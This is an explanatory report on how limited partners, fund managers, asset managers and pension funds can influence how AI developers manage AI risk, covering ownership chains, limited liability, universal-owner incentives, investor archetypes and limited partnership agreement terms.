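# How investors can influence AI risk: limited partners, fund managers, shareholders and their regulators

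## The path of money from savers to AI companies

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) need very large sums to build and run their systems. Much of the money comes from investors, many of whom manage other people's savings. For example, workers pay into a pension fund, the fund hires professional managers, and the managers buy stakes in companies. Whoever passes money along this chain gets rights in return, which give them some ability to influence how an AI company treats AI risk. Here, AI risk means the harm that building or using AI can do, from discrimination and job loss to deliberate misuse and the loss of human control over AI systems. Investors who want quicker returns may also use their influence to press a company to take more risk.

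*Asset owners* are institutions that invest for beneficiaries or for their own purposes, such as pension funds, university endowments, insurers and sovereign wealth funds, which invest for a state. They seldom pick AI companies themselves. To invest in companies whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, they use a *fund manager*, a firm that runs private funds. Some fund managers do venture capital, which backs young companies, and others do private equity, which mostly buys established ones. For shares that do trade on an exchange, asset owners hire an *asset manager*, a firm that invests in these and other securities for clients. Both kinds of manager invest in AI companies, including *frontier developers* such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet, which build the most capable general-purpose models.

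### The private route

The chain starts with a worker who pays part of each wage into a pension fund, to which the employer usually contributes too. The worker gets a claim to a future pension but has very little say over the investments, though some schemes let members elect a trustee or choose among a few funds. The trustees owe the members a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to act on their behalf with loyalty and care.

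To invest in private companies, the pension fund commits money to a venture fund. This makes it a *limited partner* (LP), an investor that supplies money to a private fund, does not run it and can lose no more than it committed. The fund manager runs the fund, usually through a separate legal entity called the *general partner* (GP). The manager asks for the committed money in instalments as it finds companies to back. The LP normally cannot withdraw before the fund has sold its holdings, which often takes ten years or more.

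In return the LP gets a share of the proceeds, regular reports and any other rights granted by the *limited partnership agreement* (LPA), the contract that binds the manager and all the LPs. Large LPs often sit on an advisory committee, and a big enough majority of LPs can usually remove the manager. LPs don't vote in the companies that the fund owns. They leave the fund's business, including those votes, to the general partner, which is why the law has traditionally shielded them from the fund's debts. The manager owes duties to the fund and its investors, although in some places the LPA can narrow these duties. The manager also keeps part of the profit, commonly about a fifth, so one successful AI company can matter a great deal to it. According to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*, at least four venture firms were in line to make ten or more times their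 investment in Anthropic.

LPs rely heavily on fund managers' judgement. *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*, an ImpactAlpha article by Johannes Lenhard and Oliver Nixon of VentureESG, a group that promotes responsible investing in venture capital, describes conversations held around the turn of 2025 with 26 of the largest asset owners that invest in venture funds. Three in four saw significant long-term investment risk in the harm that data and AI technology does to others. Only 19% thought they had enough in-house expertise to develop an approach to this risk, and the asset owners tended to rely on fund managers they admitted they could not properly evaluate. Institutions that agree to discuss responsible investing probably care about it more than most, so the three-in-four figure may overstate concern among LPs in general.

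The venture fund usually buys new shares directly from the AI company, which spends the money on chips and staff. The contract may also give the fund regular financial information, a seat on the board or a place as *board observer*, and *protective provisions*. A board observer attends meetings and receives the papers but cannot vote. Protective provisions let a class of investors block listed actions, such as a sale of the company. How many of these rights the fund gets depends on how much it invests and how badly the company needs the money. A partner in the venture firm who joins the board owes duties to the company, while the firm still owes duties to the LPs.

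### A worked example

Suppose a pension fund commits $50 million to a $1 billion venture fund, or 5% of the total. The manager then invests $40 million in an AI company worth $400 billion, buying 0.01% of it. The pension fund's share of that stake is worth $2 million, or 0.0005% of the company, and fees would reduce it slightly. A 1% stake in the company would cost $4 billion, four times the size of the venture fund.

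Multiplying the percentages shows how much of the company the pension fund has paid for. This is a poor measure of influence, because influence passes from the pension fund to the fund manager and then to the company, and the proportions differ at each step. The pension fund has no vote at the company, but it is one of perhaps twenty investors of similar size in the manager's fund, and the manager will want its money again for the next fund. The manager's influence over the company is the weaker link in this example, since a 0.01% stake is unlikely to get it a board seat. If the manager had put the same $40 million into a company worth $400 million, it would hold 10% and might well have a director there. An LP therefore has the best chance of influencing an AI company when its fund manager invests early.

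### The listed route

Here the pension fund gives its money to an asset manager, either in its own account or in a pooled fund that many clients share. Unlike an LP, the pension fund can usually withdraw its money at short notice. If it has its own account, it can also write instructions into the *mandate*, the contract on how the manager must invest, and keep the voting rights. In a pooled fund, the asset manager normally votes, though some managers let clients choose among voting policies. The manager owes its duties to the client, and the pension fund's trustees still owe theirs to the members.

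The asset manager then buys shares in companies such as Alphabet or Microsoft, nearly always from another investor, so the company receives nothing from the trade. The shares come with a right to any dividends and a vote at the annual meeting, including on who sits on the board. Securities law requires the company to publish its accounts and describe its main risks. An ordinary shareholder has no right to inside information and no contract with the company in which to negotiate for more.

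Much of this money follows an index, a published list of companies usually weighted by market value, so nobody at the pension fund or the asset manager decides to buy any particular company. The MSCI World, one of the best-known indices, covers 1,248 companies in 23 developed countries, which MSCI (2026) valued at $89.6 trillion at the end of October 2026. A pension fund with $10 billion in a fund that tracks it would own about $411 million of Microsoft and $328 million of Alphabet, roughly 0.011% of each company's publicly tradable shares. The asset manager, which votes on behalf of many such clients, may control several percent of those shares.

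The two routes overlap because Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic, as KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* describes. Pension funds that held shares in either company therefore had an indirect interest in Anthropic while it was still private. Benham and MacLellan's *AI Exposure Is a Total Portfolio Question* points out that pension plans are also exposed to AI through private credit, real estate, infrastructure and bonds. Lenders and landlords can negotiate contract terms, but they normally have no shareholder vote.

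### Why shareholders do not manage the company

Shareholders own part of a company but have no right to run it. The company is a separate legal person that owns the data centres and models and employs the staff. What a shareholder owns is a share, which carries votes and a claim on profits. Under company law in the United States and most other countries, shareholders elect a board of directors, which is responsible for managing the company and appoints the chief executive.

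The law leaves company decisions to directors for practical reasons. Microsoft's shares change hands all day, and it has a vast number of shareholders. They could not decide together whether a new model is ready for release, and most would lack the facts. Ordinary shareholders also generally owe no one a duty when they vote, so they may vote in their own interest or not vote at all. Directors, by contrast, owe duties to the company and its shareholders as a body, and a court can hold them to account.

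A shareholder who thinks a model is dangerous cannot order the company to withhold it. They can ask the company to do so, vote against directors, propose a resolution at the annual meeting (usually advisory in the United States) or sell their shares. A shareholder with most of the votes, however, can replace the board and so controls the company in practice.

### How much money is involved

Venture capital has moved heavily into AI. The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) reports that AI firms received $258.7 billion of the $427.1 billion invested worldwide in 2025, or 61%, up from 30% in 2022. In the third quarter of 2026, AI startups took 64% of venture funding, or $102 billion of $159 billion, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), although the share was lower than in the previous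 two quarters. The 61% and 64% figures are not strictly comparable because the later one comes from the data firm Crunchbase, whereas the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* uses data from Preqin.

For an investor who wants influence, the size of individual deals matters as much as the total invested. According to the OECD, deals above $100 million made up about 73% of the value of AI venture investment in 2025, and deals above $1 billion made up about half. International Business Times reported that a record 27 companies, not all of them in AI, raised $1 billion or more in the third quarter of 2026. The data company Databricks and the AI developer Safe Superintelligence raised $5 billion each. A fund that put $40 million into a $5 billion round would supply 0.8% of it. The company could easily replace such an investor, so the investor would have little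 bargaining power.

Pension funds supply part of this money, though nobody has published a precise figure for how much pension money reaches AI companies. US public pension funds committed $100.9 billion to private equity in 2025, 24% more than the year before (Didymus, 2026, *Public pensions lifted PE commitments 24% last year to $100.9bn*). Most private equity has nothing to do with frontier AI, but some of the biggest US public plans stand to gain from Anthropic's stock market listing (Hornstein, *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*).

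Seven listed companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX) make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index, according to *What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott, 2026). MSCI's weights at the end of October support this figure. The six other than SpaceX made up 18.4% of the index, and SpaceX could have added at most 1.3 percentage points because it ranked outside the ten largest companies. If Apple also counted as an AI company, the share would be about a quarter.

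Equable Institute, a US research group on pensions, estimates that the 25 largest US public pension systems hold between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related companies, including Apple and Tesla, as reported in Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*. CalPERS, the Californian public employees' fund, had $65.2 billion in these companies in June 2026, or 10.4% of its assets, and Colorado's PERA had 18.7%. Much of this investment probably comes from tracking stock indexes rather than from any view on AI. Equable's *The many ways AI will reshape pensions* says that most trustees and beneficiaries do not realise how large the exposure is.

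### Four levers

An investor's place in the chain determines which of four kinds of influence it can use. It can attach conditions to its money, as an LP does in its contract with a fund manager and a fund manager does in its contract with a company. If it invests enough at an early enough stage, it can take a board seat and help make the company's decisions. It can ask directors and executives for changes, which investors call *engagement*, and vote its shares accordingly. It can also decline to invest, whether for the first time or again, or sell what it holds.

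Investors can use any of these levers, such as a vote or a board seat, to push for caution or for speed, depending on their outlook on AI. Caldecott sets out seven outlooks that an investor might hold. In one, the main concern is catastrophe and loss of control; in another, it is moving too slowly and forgoing the benefits. Caldecott adds that few investors have worked out what they believe. Investors who know their outlook still need to tell careful companies from careless ones. Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes, Fehlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, argue that investors have no shared set of disclosures or indicators for this, and that many struggle to distinguish companies that manage AI risks well from those that merely promise to.

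### From private to public ownership

Frontier developers are now listing on the stock market. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has delayed its listing. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that Altman, its chief executive, called September an "ill-advised moment to go public". By December the company was aiming to list in the first half of 2027 and was seeking up to $20 billion from investors in the meantime, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but it lowered both figures after investors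 showed less interest than it expected. Reluctant investors can evidently change the terms on which a frontier developer raises money, whatever their reasons.

Listing on a stock exchange changes how investors can influence a company. Early investors' contractual rights, such as protective provisions and the right to name a director, commonly end when the company lists and their preferred shares convert to common shares. A company that can sell shares to the whole market also has less need to accept any one investor's conditions. But anyone can then buy or sell shares on any trading day and vote the shares they hold, and the company has to publish information it used to give only to a few backers.

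Index funds also buy shares in AI companies, and the index rules determine when. According to Caldecott, SpaceX is already in the MSCI World. The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, admits a company only after its shares have traded for twelve months, according to Chief Investment Officer. Once an index includes a frontier developer, every pension fund that tracks the index becomes a part-owner, even if its trustees have never discussed AI.

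## When reducing AI risk pays an investor

Pension trustees and fund managers look after other people's money, so they usually need a financial reason to use their influence over an AI company to reduce risk (whether the law lets trustees act on wider grounds is a separate question). Reducing AI risk pays some investors. Whether it pays a particular investor depends on who would bear the harm, what else the investor owns and who covers the cost of persuading the company.

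### Harm to the company and harm to others

An AI company bears some of the cost of the harm it causes. A developer whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may have to pay damages and may lose business customers to a competitor. Both lower the value of its shares, so even a shareholder who cares only about that value should want precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent.

The same goes for harm that leads governments to restrict AI. *Silicon Boundaries*, a joint project of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and Theia Finance Labs, uses the term "Silicon Bubble" for the risk that AI investments lose value because society constrains AI. An investor who asks a company for caution because it expects new rules is still only protecting its stake in that company. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita 2023) makes the same point about climate change.

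Other harm falls on people with no stake in the company, such as workers whose jobs disappear or a hospital that criminals attack with AI-written code. If humans lost control of a powerful AI system, the harm could fall on everyone. Economists call such harms *externalities*. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which gathered the judgements of more than 270 experts, found that those most vulnerable to AI risks are not those most responsible for addressing them. Courts can make the company pay for some of the harm, but only if the victims can show what caused their loss, the law gives them a claim and the company has the money.

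### How limited liability weakens the motive

Shareholders can lose everything they put into a company but nothing more. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm and failing as a result. The expected harm is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion. The shareholders' expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Everyone else bears the other $45 billion, even if the company's entire value goes to its victims. A company of this size is not far-fetched: Anthropic's funding round in May valued it at $965 billion, according to Caldecott (2026), in *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?*

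Now suppose the company could remove the risk by spending $20 billion. Society would be $30 billion better off and the shareholders $15 billion worse off. Shareholders who own nothing else would reject any precaution that cost more than $5 billion. They would also gain from skipping safety tests if an earlier launch added $6 billion to the company's value.

The gap widens as the possible harm grows. If the accident caused $10 trillion of harm instead of $5 trillion, the shareholders' expected loss would still be $5 billion. For a $1 billion accident there may be no gap, since the company can pay in full. Limited liability therefore matters a great deal for catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a loss of control, but little for most discrimination or privacy cases.

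### The universal owner

Most large asset owners hold shares in thousands of companies, so when one company harms the rest of the economy, some of that harm lowers their own returns. Investors this widely diversified have been called *universal owners* since the 1990s. The corporate governance writers Robert Monks and Nell Minow argued in 1996 that a pension fund can take pollution and retraining into account, though the owner of a single company would regard them as unacceptable expenses.

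James Hawley and Andrew Williams built a theory on this. In *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism* (1997), they observed that pension funds, mutual funds and similar institutions had come to own over half the shares of the 1,000 largest US companies. In *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism*, they argued that such extensive diversification had made these institutions universal owners. The idea has gained followers partly because, as Dharmapala and Khanna note in *Controlling Externalities*, many people doubt that regulation and lawsuits do enough to make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

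*Systematic Stewardship*, by the law professor Jeffrey Gordon (2022), instead bases the argument on portfolio theory, which divides risk into two kinds. *Idiosyncratic* risk affects one company, and an investor can remove it by holding many companies. *Systematic* risk affects the whole market, so diversification doesn't protect against it. If Burger King becomes better run, it will probably take customers from McDonald's, so an index fund that owns both gains little. A financial crisis, by contrast, hurts almost everything the fund owns. Gordon concludes that index funds should focus on reducing systematic risk. They might, for instance, back the managers of a large bank against activist shareholders who want it to take more risk.

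Gordon proposes climate change, financial instability and, more tentatively, social instability as systematic risks. AI is not on the list, but catastrophic AI risk fits the theory well. Gordon admits that no single company's emissions could cause a climate shock, whereas the failure of one bank, Lehman Brothers, spread through the financial system. If one badly controlled model could damage the whole economy, a frontier developer is more like the bank.

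### The argument as an inequality

A diversified investor gains from a safety measure if

βD > αC + e

Here β is the investor's share of the whole economy and D is how much the measure reduces the economy's expected loss. On the other side, α is the investor's share of the developer, C is what the measure costs the developer (after any savings, such as fewer lawsuits) and e is what the investor spends on engagement.

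Suppose a very large investor owns 0.5% of the economy and 5% of an AI developer. A measure to reduce AI risk would cost the developer $10 billion and spare the economy an expected loss of $200 billion. The investor's share of the avoided loss is 0.5% of $200 billion, or $1 billion, and its share of the cost is 5% of $10 billion, or $0.5 billion. It gains $0.5 billion, minus whatever it spends on engagement.

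A venture fund that has the same 5% stake and owns little else has a β of roughly zero. It pays the same $0.5 billion and gets almost nothing back. The table also includes a pension fund with a five-hundredth of the large investor's holdings. All the figures are illustrative.

| Investor | Share of economy (β) | Share of developer (α) | Part of the $200 billion saved | Part of the $10 billion cost | Result before e |
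|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large diversified investor | 0.5% | 5% | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | Gains $0.5 billion |
| Pension fund | 0.001% | 0.01% | $2 million | $1 million | Gains $1 million |
| Concentrated venture fund | 0% | 5% | $0 | $0.5 billion | Loses $0.5 billion |

The two diversified investors each own a percentage of the developer that is ten times their percentage of the economy. The direction of this gap is realistic, because somebody who owned 5% of every listed company would own much less than 5% of the whole economy, which also includes private firms, homes and workers' future earnings. At this ratio, a diversified investor should want a measure only if it saves the economy more than $10 for every $1 it costs the developer.

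The universal-owner motive therefore only partly corrects the incentive problem that limited liability creates. In the earlier example of a company with a 1% chance of a $5 trillion accident, the very large investor bears 5% of the shareholders' expected $5 billion loss and 0.5% of the $45 billion that falls on everyone else, a total of $475 million. Because it would also bear 5% of the cost of any precaution, it would accept one that cost the company up to $9.5 billion. Shareholders who own nothing else would accept a cost of up to $5 billion, while society would benefit from spending up to $50 billion.

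When rivals pick up business that a careful developer loses, a diversified investor loses proportionally less than the developer does. If the developer loses $10 billion of business and its listed rivals gain $6 billion of it, an investor with 5% of all of them loses $0.2 billion, which is 5% of the net $4 billion. The venture fund's loss is offset this way only if it has also backed the rivals.

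A pension fund may own shares across the whole economy and also be an LP in the venture fund. It could then gain overall from a safety measure that the venture fund's manager has good reason to resist.

### Why asset managers have weaker motives than their clients

In a pooled fund, the asset manager votes the shares and engages with companies, but nearly all the gain goes to its clients. Suppose the manager earns 0.05% of assets a year. If a safety measure makes the clients' portfolio $0.5 billion more valuable, the manager's fees rise by about $250,000 a year. The manager normally has to pay for engagement out of those fees.

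Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, describe the general problem. In their example, a manager holds $1 billion of a company's shares, charges 0.1% a year and can raise the value of the holding by $1 million. The clients would want the manager to spend up to $1 million to achieve this gain. The manager would collect an extra $1,000 a year, which is worth $10,000 today if the income lasts for ever and the discount rate is 10%. The manager therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $10,000, or 1% of the gain. On the same assumptions, the extra $250,000 a year is worth $2.5 million today, or 0.5% of the clients' $0.5 billion.

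Doing the work well also does little to attract clients, because a rival fund that tracks the same index gets the same benefit without doing it. Bebchuk and Hirst add that index fund managers have reasons to defer to company executives, including business ties with the companies and fear of a political backlash. They found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, devoted little staff time to most of the companies they owned and tended to vote with management. These findings predate the AI boom, but a manager that charges a small percentage of assets still earns little from raising the value of those assets.

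Gordon partly accepts this. Low fees leave little money for research on individual companies, so Gordon recommends "rational reticence", in which index funds mostly react to proposals from more specialised shareholders instead of starting campaigns. Voting for a well-drafted proposal on AI safety costs very little, which makes e small, but somebody still has to pay the specialists. Gordon also cites research by José Azar and colleagues as evidence that engagement by the three managers has reduced companies' carbon emissions, so engagement can have an effect even when incentives are weak. *Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon, 2023), a reply to the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, acknowledges that current institutions and politics limit how deeply asset managers can engage, but maintains that law and practice have already moved beyond judging each company in isolation.

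An asset owner that votes its own shares is in a better position, because it pays for the engagement and keeps its whole share of the gain. *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* proposes the term "universal manager" for the big index fund firms to stop people confusing them with universal owners. A large pension or sovereign wealth fund with its own staff fits the theory of universal ownership much better than BlackRock.

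### Free riding

Even an asset owner with the right incentives may prefer to let someone else act. When the very large investor persuades the developer to adopt the measure, it pays the full cost of engagement, e, and receives $1 billion of the $200 billion benefit. The other $199 billion goes to people and institutions that paid nothing towards the engagement. An investor that leaves engagement to others still receives its share of the benefit if they succeed, but if every investor does this, nobody engages.

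Smaller investors are the most tempted to leave the work to others. The pension fund in the table gains $1 million before costs, which a few specialist staff and some legal advice could easily use up. If fifty similar funds shared the cost, each would pay very little, but each would still save money by leaving the group. Even if they all stayed, pooling would not fully solve the problem. Bebchuk and Hirst observe that the amount of stewardship that is best for a fund's own investors is generally below what is best for society, because others benefit from it too.

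AI companies have a similar problem among themselves. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that each developer can slow only its own work, so one that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Kahan and Rock raised the same objection about oil, that state-owned producers may pump more if ExxonMobil pumps less.

If rivals' models recreate 80% of the danger that one developer's restraint removes, D falls from $200 billion to $40 billion and the very large investor's share of it falls to $0.2 billion. The measure then no longer pays unless most of the lost business goes to rivals that the investor also owns. The objection is strong against a unilateral pause but much weaker against measures that stop a developer's own systems from doing damage, such as better security around its models, because a competitor's carelessness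 does not undo them. The objection also gives a universal owner a reason to ask every developer for the same thing at once, or to support regulation that binds them all.

### Estimating the loss avoided

Nobody knows D for catastrophic AI risk. It is the size of the loss multiplied by how much the measure lowers its probability, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to estimate either from. The $200 billion in the example could stand for a $20 trillion loss that becomes one percentage point less likely. If the measure lowers the probability by only 0.1 percentage points, D is $20 billion and the very large investor loses $0.4 billion. The investor breaks even if the probability falls by 0.5 percentage points.

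Expert judgement is far too imprecise to settle a difference that small. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, while other people regard the idea as science fiction. Estimating how much one safety measure changes the risk is harder still. Pension funds already struggle to quantify more familiar problems. In Sustainable Investor's *a new system for stewardship*, one practitioner calls it "nearly impossible" to model how low wages and inequality eventually reduce a fund's returns, and says many funds are stuck because they think the subject is important but can't put numbers on it.

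The inequality may understate the case for caution because it includes only average outcomes, whereas most investors would pay extra to avoid a disaster that hits everything they own at once. Selling the developer's shares would not protect them from such a disaster.

In other respects, the value of an investor's portfolio leaves out most of what matters. An investor cannot lose more than its whole portfolio, so in financial terms human extinction is no worse than a complete market wipeout. Tallarita says climate change affects index funds through its effects on large companies, not on small firms or consumers, and even then mostly in rich countries. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but supply only 8% of the revenues of the companies held by BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds. Gordon also warns that savers have interests apart from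 their portfolios and that share ownership is very unequal.

Job loss is the clearest AI example. If companies replace staff with cheaper AI systems, profits may rise while workers suffer, and a diversified shareholder could gain overall. The universal-owner argument then gives no reason for restraint unless unemployment cuts consumer spending or causes enough unrest to damage the economy. The argument is stronger for sabotage, financial crises and loss of control, which also destroy wealth.

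Tallarita's objection about the distant future carries less weight for AI than for climate change. Suppose an investor owns 1% of the world economy and could bring about a $1 trillion benefit in 2150. In 2023 it would have paid up to $809 million for this at a discount rate of 2% a year, but only about $2 million at 7%, which is closer to the rate used in stock markets. If the benefit came in ten years, the two figures would be about $8.2 billion and $5.1 billion. Investors who think an AI catastrophe could happen within a decade therefore cannot dismiss it as too remote.

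Two other problems that Tallarita raises do apply to AI. First, index funds have little influence over companies that are private or have a controlling shareholder, and several AI developers fit one of those descriptions. Second, one asset manager runs many funds with conflicting interests. A measure that costs AI developers money but protects everyone else could benefit a manager's global fund and hurt its technology fund, and the manager owes duties to the clients of both. Tallarita also fears that trusting index funds to reduce risk could weaken public support for regulation.

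### Disagreement about which risk matters

Investors who accept all of this reasoning can still want opposite things from a company, because they disagree about what AI will do. In October 2026, the Silicon Boundaries project published a research note that tries to map this disagreement. The project's central idea is a "safe operating space". Above it, AI contributes more to social instability than it brings in benefits, while below it, society forgoes benefits and investors have paid for computing capacity that nobody needs. The first version of the framework lists 45 boundaries, in areas from mental health to financial stability. The project is still working out usable thresholds for them, so it can't yet provide a figure for D.

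The note asks fifteen questions, each with two possible answers. As Caldecott, who co-directs the project, explains, five concern the frontier, such as whether progress should slow down and whether developers should submit to independent audits. Three concern power, including whether competition authorities should stop a few alliances of AI labs and cloud providers from dominating the industry. The remaining seven concern uses of AI, among them military work and training on creators' work without consent. Fifteen two-way questions allow 32,768 combinations, but in practice certain answers tend to go together, and Caldecott and colleagues group them into seven archetypes:

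| Archetype | The risk it puts first |
|---|---|
| Safety first | Catastrophe and loss of control |
| Security first | A rival power gaining a decisive lead |
| Fairness first | Present harm to workers, children, information and communities near data centres |
| Growth first | Moving too slowly and missing the benefits |
| Power spread | A few firms or states controlling AI |
| Self-reliance | Having to rely on other countries for AI models, chips and cloud computing |
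| Capital discipline | Spending on AI that far outstrips what it earns, with losses across the financial system |

The archetypes come from public debate rather than a survey, so they don't show how many investors hold each view. They help explain why investors agree more easily on procedure than on substance. Caldecott notes that a coalition with more than $11 trillion in assets issued joint expectations on AI governance in October, including published policies and board oversight. The coalition took no position on whether the most capable models should be open, or on who should pay when AI displaces workers.

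The growth-first view most directly challenges the case for caution. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* associates it with the investor Marc Andreessen and others around the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), who regard faster technological progress as a moral imperative and think that slowing AI down blocks advances that would save lives. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) reported that Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, said that year that it would oppose political candidates who wanted to "choke off important technologies". A venture firm with stakes in AI companies has a financial interest in this view, but the view could still be right.

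In the inequality, delay reduces D and can make it negative. Suppose the measure that avoids $200 billion of expected harm also postpones medical and scientific advances worth $300 billion to the economy. D is then minus $100 billion. The very large investor loses $0.5 billion through its share of the economy and another $0.5 billion through its share of the developer, while the venture fund loses only the second amount. A universal owner who believes these figures has twice as much reason as the venture fund to press the developer to go faster.

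Safety-first investors can reply that society can usually make up for a delay but may never recover from a catastrophe, and that a serious accident could set AI back by years by turning the public against it. How much the two camps disagree depends on the safety measure. Withholding a finished model for a year could mean losing large benefits. Protecting the model from theft causes very little delay, and growth-first investors have good reason to want that protection too.

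## What limited partners can ask of fund managers

An LP has the most influence over a fund manager before it signs the contract. Private funds are usually *blind pools*, in which LPs commit their money first and the manager picks the companies over the next few years. After signing, an LP must pay its share of each investment, even one in an AI company it considers reckless, unless the contract lets it opt out. It regains some influence a few years later, when the manager wants money for another fund.

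These contracts are private, but the Institutional Limited Partners Association (ILPA), a trade body for LPs, publishes a template, the *Model Limited Partnership Agreement* (2020). Lawyers wrote it for buyout funds under ILPA's direction, so a popular venture manager would probably offer LPs less. The template has no clause on AI, but several of its general clauses could cover AI risk. Its voting thresholds show how many other LPs an investor would have to persuade.

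### Choosing the manager

An LP can't inspect companies that the manager hasn't chosen yet, so it has to judge the manager by its earlier funds. It can ask which companies in those funds build AI systems, whether the manager ever turned down or changed a deal because of AI risk, and what the manager did when something went wrong. It should also ask how large a stake the manager usually takes in each company. ILPA's *Engaging Venture Capital GPs on ESG* (2023) notes that minority investors may have limited influence, and that some venture managers fear extra checks would slow them down when they compete for a deal.

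If a manager refuses to discuss AI risk, the LP can invest elsewhere. But an LP that insisted on existing expertise would have few venture managers to choose from. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the investor networks Reframe Venture and ImpactVC and the non-profit Project Liberty Institute surveyed 56 venture investors (Fehlinger 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey*). Only 14% of those investors rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as good, and 27% thought they had enough in-house expertise, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. An LP might get further by asking a manager to hire an expert, or pay for outside advice, by an agreed date.

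### The due diligence questionnaire

LPs normally send a prospective manager a long due diligence questionnaire (DDQ). ILPA (2021) publishes a standard one because LPs and their advisers had written many versions of their own, which had become a heavy burden on everyone. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an international network of investors, publishes companion questionnaires on responsible investment. Its *Venture Capital Responsible Investment DDQ* (2022) lists documents an LP can request, such as the manager's exclusion and whistleblowing policies. Its *Private Equity DDQ* (2025) comes with a separate climate module, which LPs could use as a template for one on AI.

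ILPA's *Responsible AI Quick Guide for Asset Owners* (2024) suggests nine questions about AI that an LP can ask a manager, including how the manager checks a company's AI governance before investing, how it will raise responsible AI with the company's executives, and whether it has any expertise of its own. The guide covers the risks of bias, loss of privacy, job loss, carbon emissions and the lack of diversity in AI teams. An LP worried about misuse or loss of human control has to add its own questions, such as whether the manager would fund a developer that had no plan for withholding a dangerous model, and who on the manager's staff can judge the results of a safety test.

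Limited partners need to word their questions about AI carefully, because a manager could truthfully say that it has an AI policy without having considered the AI companies it funds. Cambridge Associates' *2025 PI Operational DDQ Analysis* (2026) found that 80% of the managers it reviewed used AI and 49% had a formal AI policy, but these figures concern the managers' own use of AI.

In the February 2025 survey by Project Liberty Institute and VentureESG mentioned earlier, 75% of LPs saw harm from data and AI as an investment risk. Only 19% had enough expertise in the subject, while 75% felt they had enough in environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters generally. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports that 88% were interested in evidence-based questions on data and AI to put to venture managers.

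The sample was small. The organisers talked to more than 50 institutions in the EU, the UK, the United States and Canada, but Fehlinger does not say how many answered the survey. The 26 asset owners that ImpactAlpha mentioned cannot all have answered every question, because no whole number out of 26 comes to 75%. The percentages would fit as few as 16 respondents. With a sample of that size, one LP changing its answer would move a result by about six percentage points.

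The 2026 follow-up surveyed managers instead. ImpactAlpha reported that about half expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised a fund. American LPs were asking about AI risk directly and avoiding the ESG label, which has become politically awkward in the United States. European managers reported strong pressure from LPs but little recent increase. Even so, UK Private Capital (2026) reported that fewer than half of the managers surveyed included responsible AI in their checks on companies. LPs are evidently asking more questions, but neither survey measured whether the questions changed any investment.

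A manager can answer vaguely or leave a question blank, and an LP that invests anyway loses its best chance to insist on a clear answer. Even a good answer may not bind the manager, because the signed contract normally replaces earlier understandings. An LP that relies on a particular answer should have it written into the contract.

### Terms that bind the whole fund

A restriction in the limited partnership agreement applies to all the fund's money. Under the Institutional Limited Partners Association's template, the fund may make only investments that fit an agreed investment policy. That policy could, for example, rule out developers that release frontier models without outside safety testing. The template also requires the fund to follow the manager's own ESG policy, so any AI commitment in that policy becomes a contractual duty. The parties can also cap the share of the fund that goes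 into one company or sector, and the manager then needs consent from a committee of limited partners to exceed the cap.

Managers will resist terms that rule out profitable deals, and so may other LPs, whose returns are also at stake. Once the contract is signed, restrictions are hard to add or remove. Changing the investment policy takes the consent of LPs with more than 90% of commitments, so two LPs with 5% each could block a change. A ten-year fund whose contract was signed in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, may hold AI companies until 2030 or beyond.

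If the manager won't restrict the whole fund, an LP can ask for an *excuse right*, which lets it stay out of particular investments. Before joining, the LP shows the manager a written policy, perhaps one against funding AI weapons, and the manager agrees in writing that breaking it would seriously harm the LP. When the manager calls for money, it must name the company and give at least ten business days' notice. The LP has five business days to send a certificate from one of its executives saying the investment would probably cause such harm. The LP then pays nothing towards that company and receives none of the profit, but its money remains available for the fund's other investments.

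An LP that refuses to pay and has no excuse is in default. If it still hasn't paid five business days after a warning, the manager may keep the LP's share of the fund's proceeds or take the LP's entire stake without compensation. The manager may also sell the stake for half of what the LP paid in or half of the stake's current value, whichever is lower.

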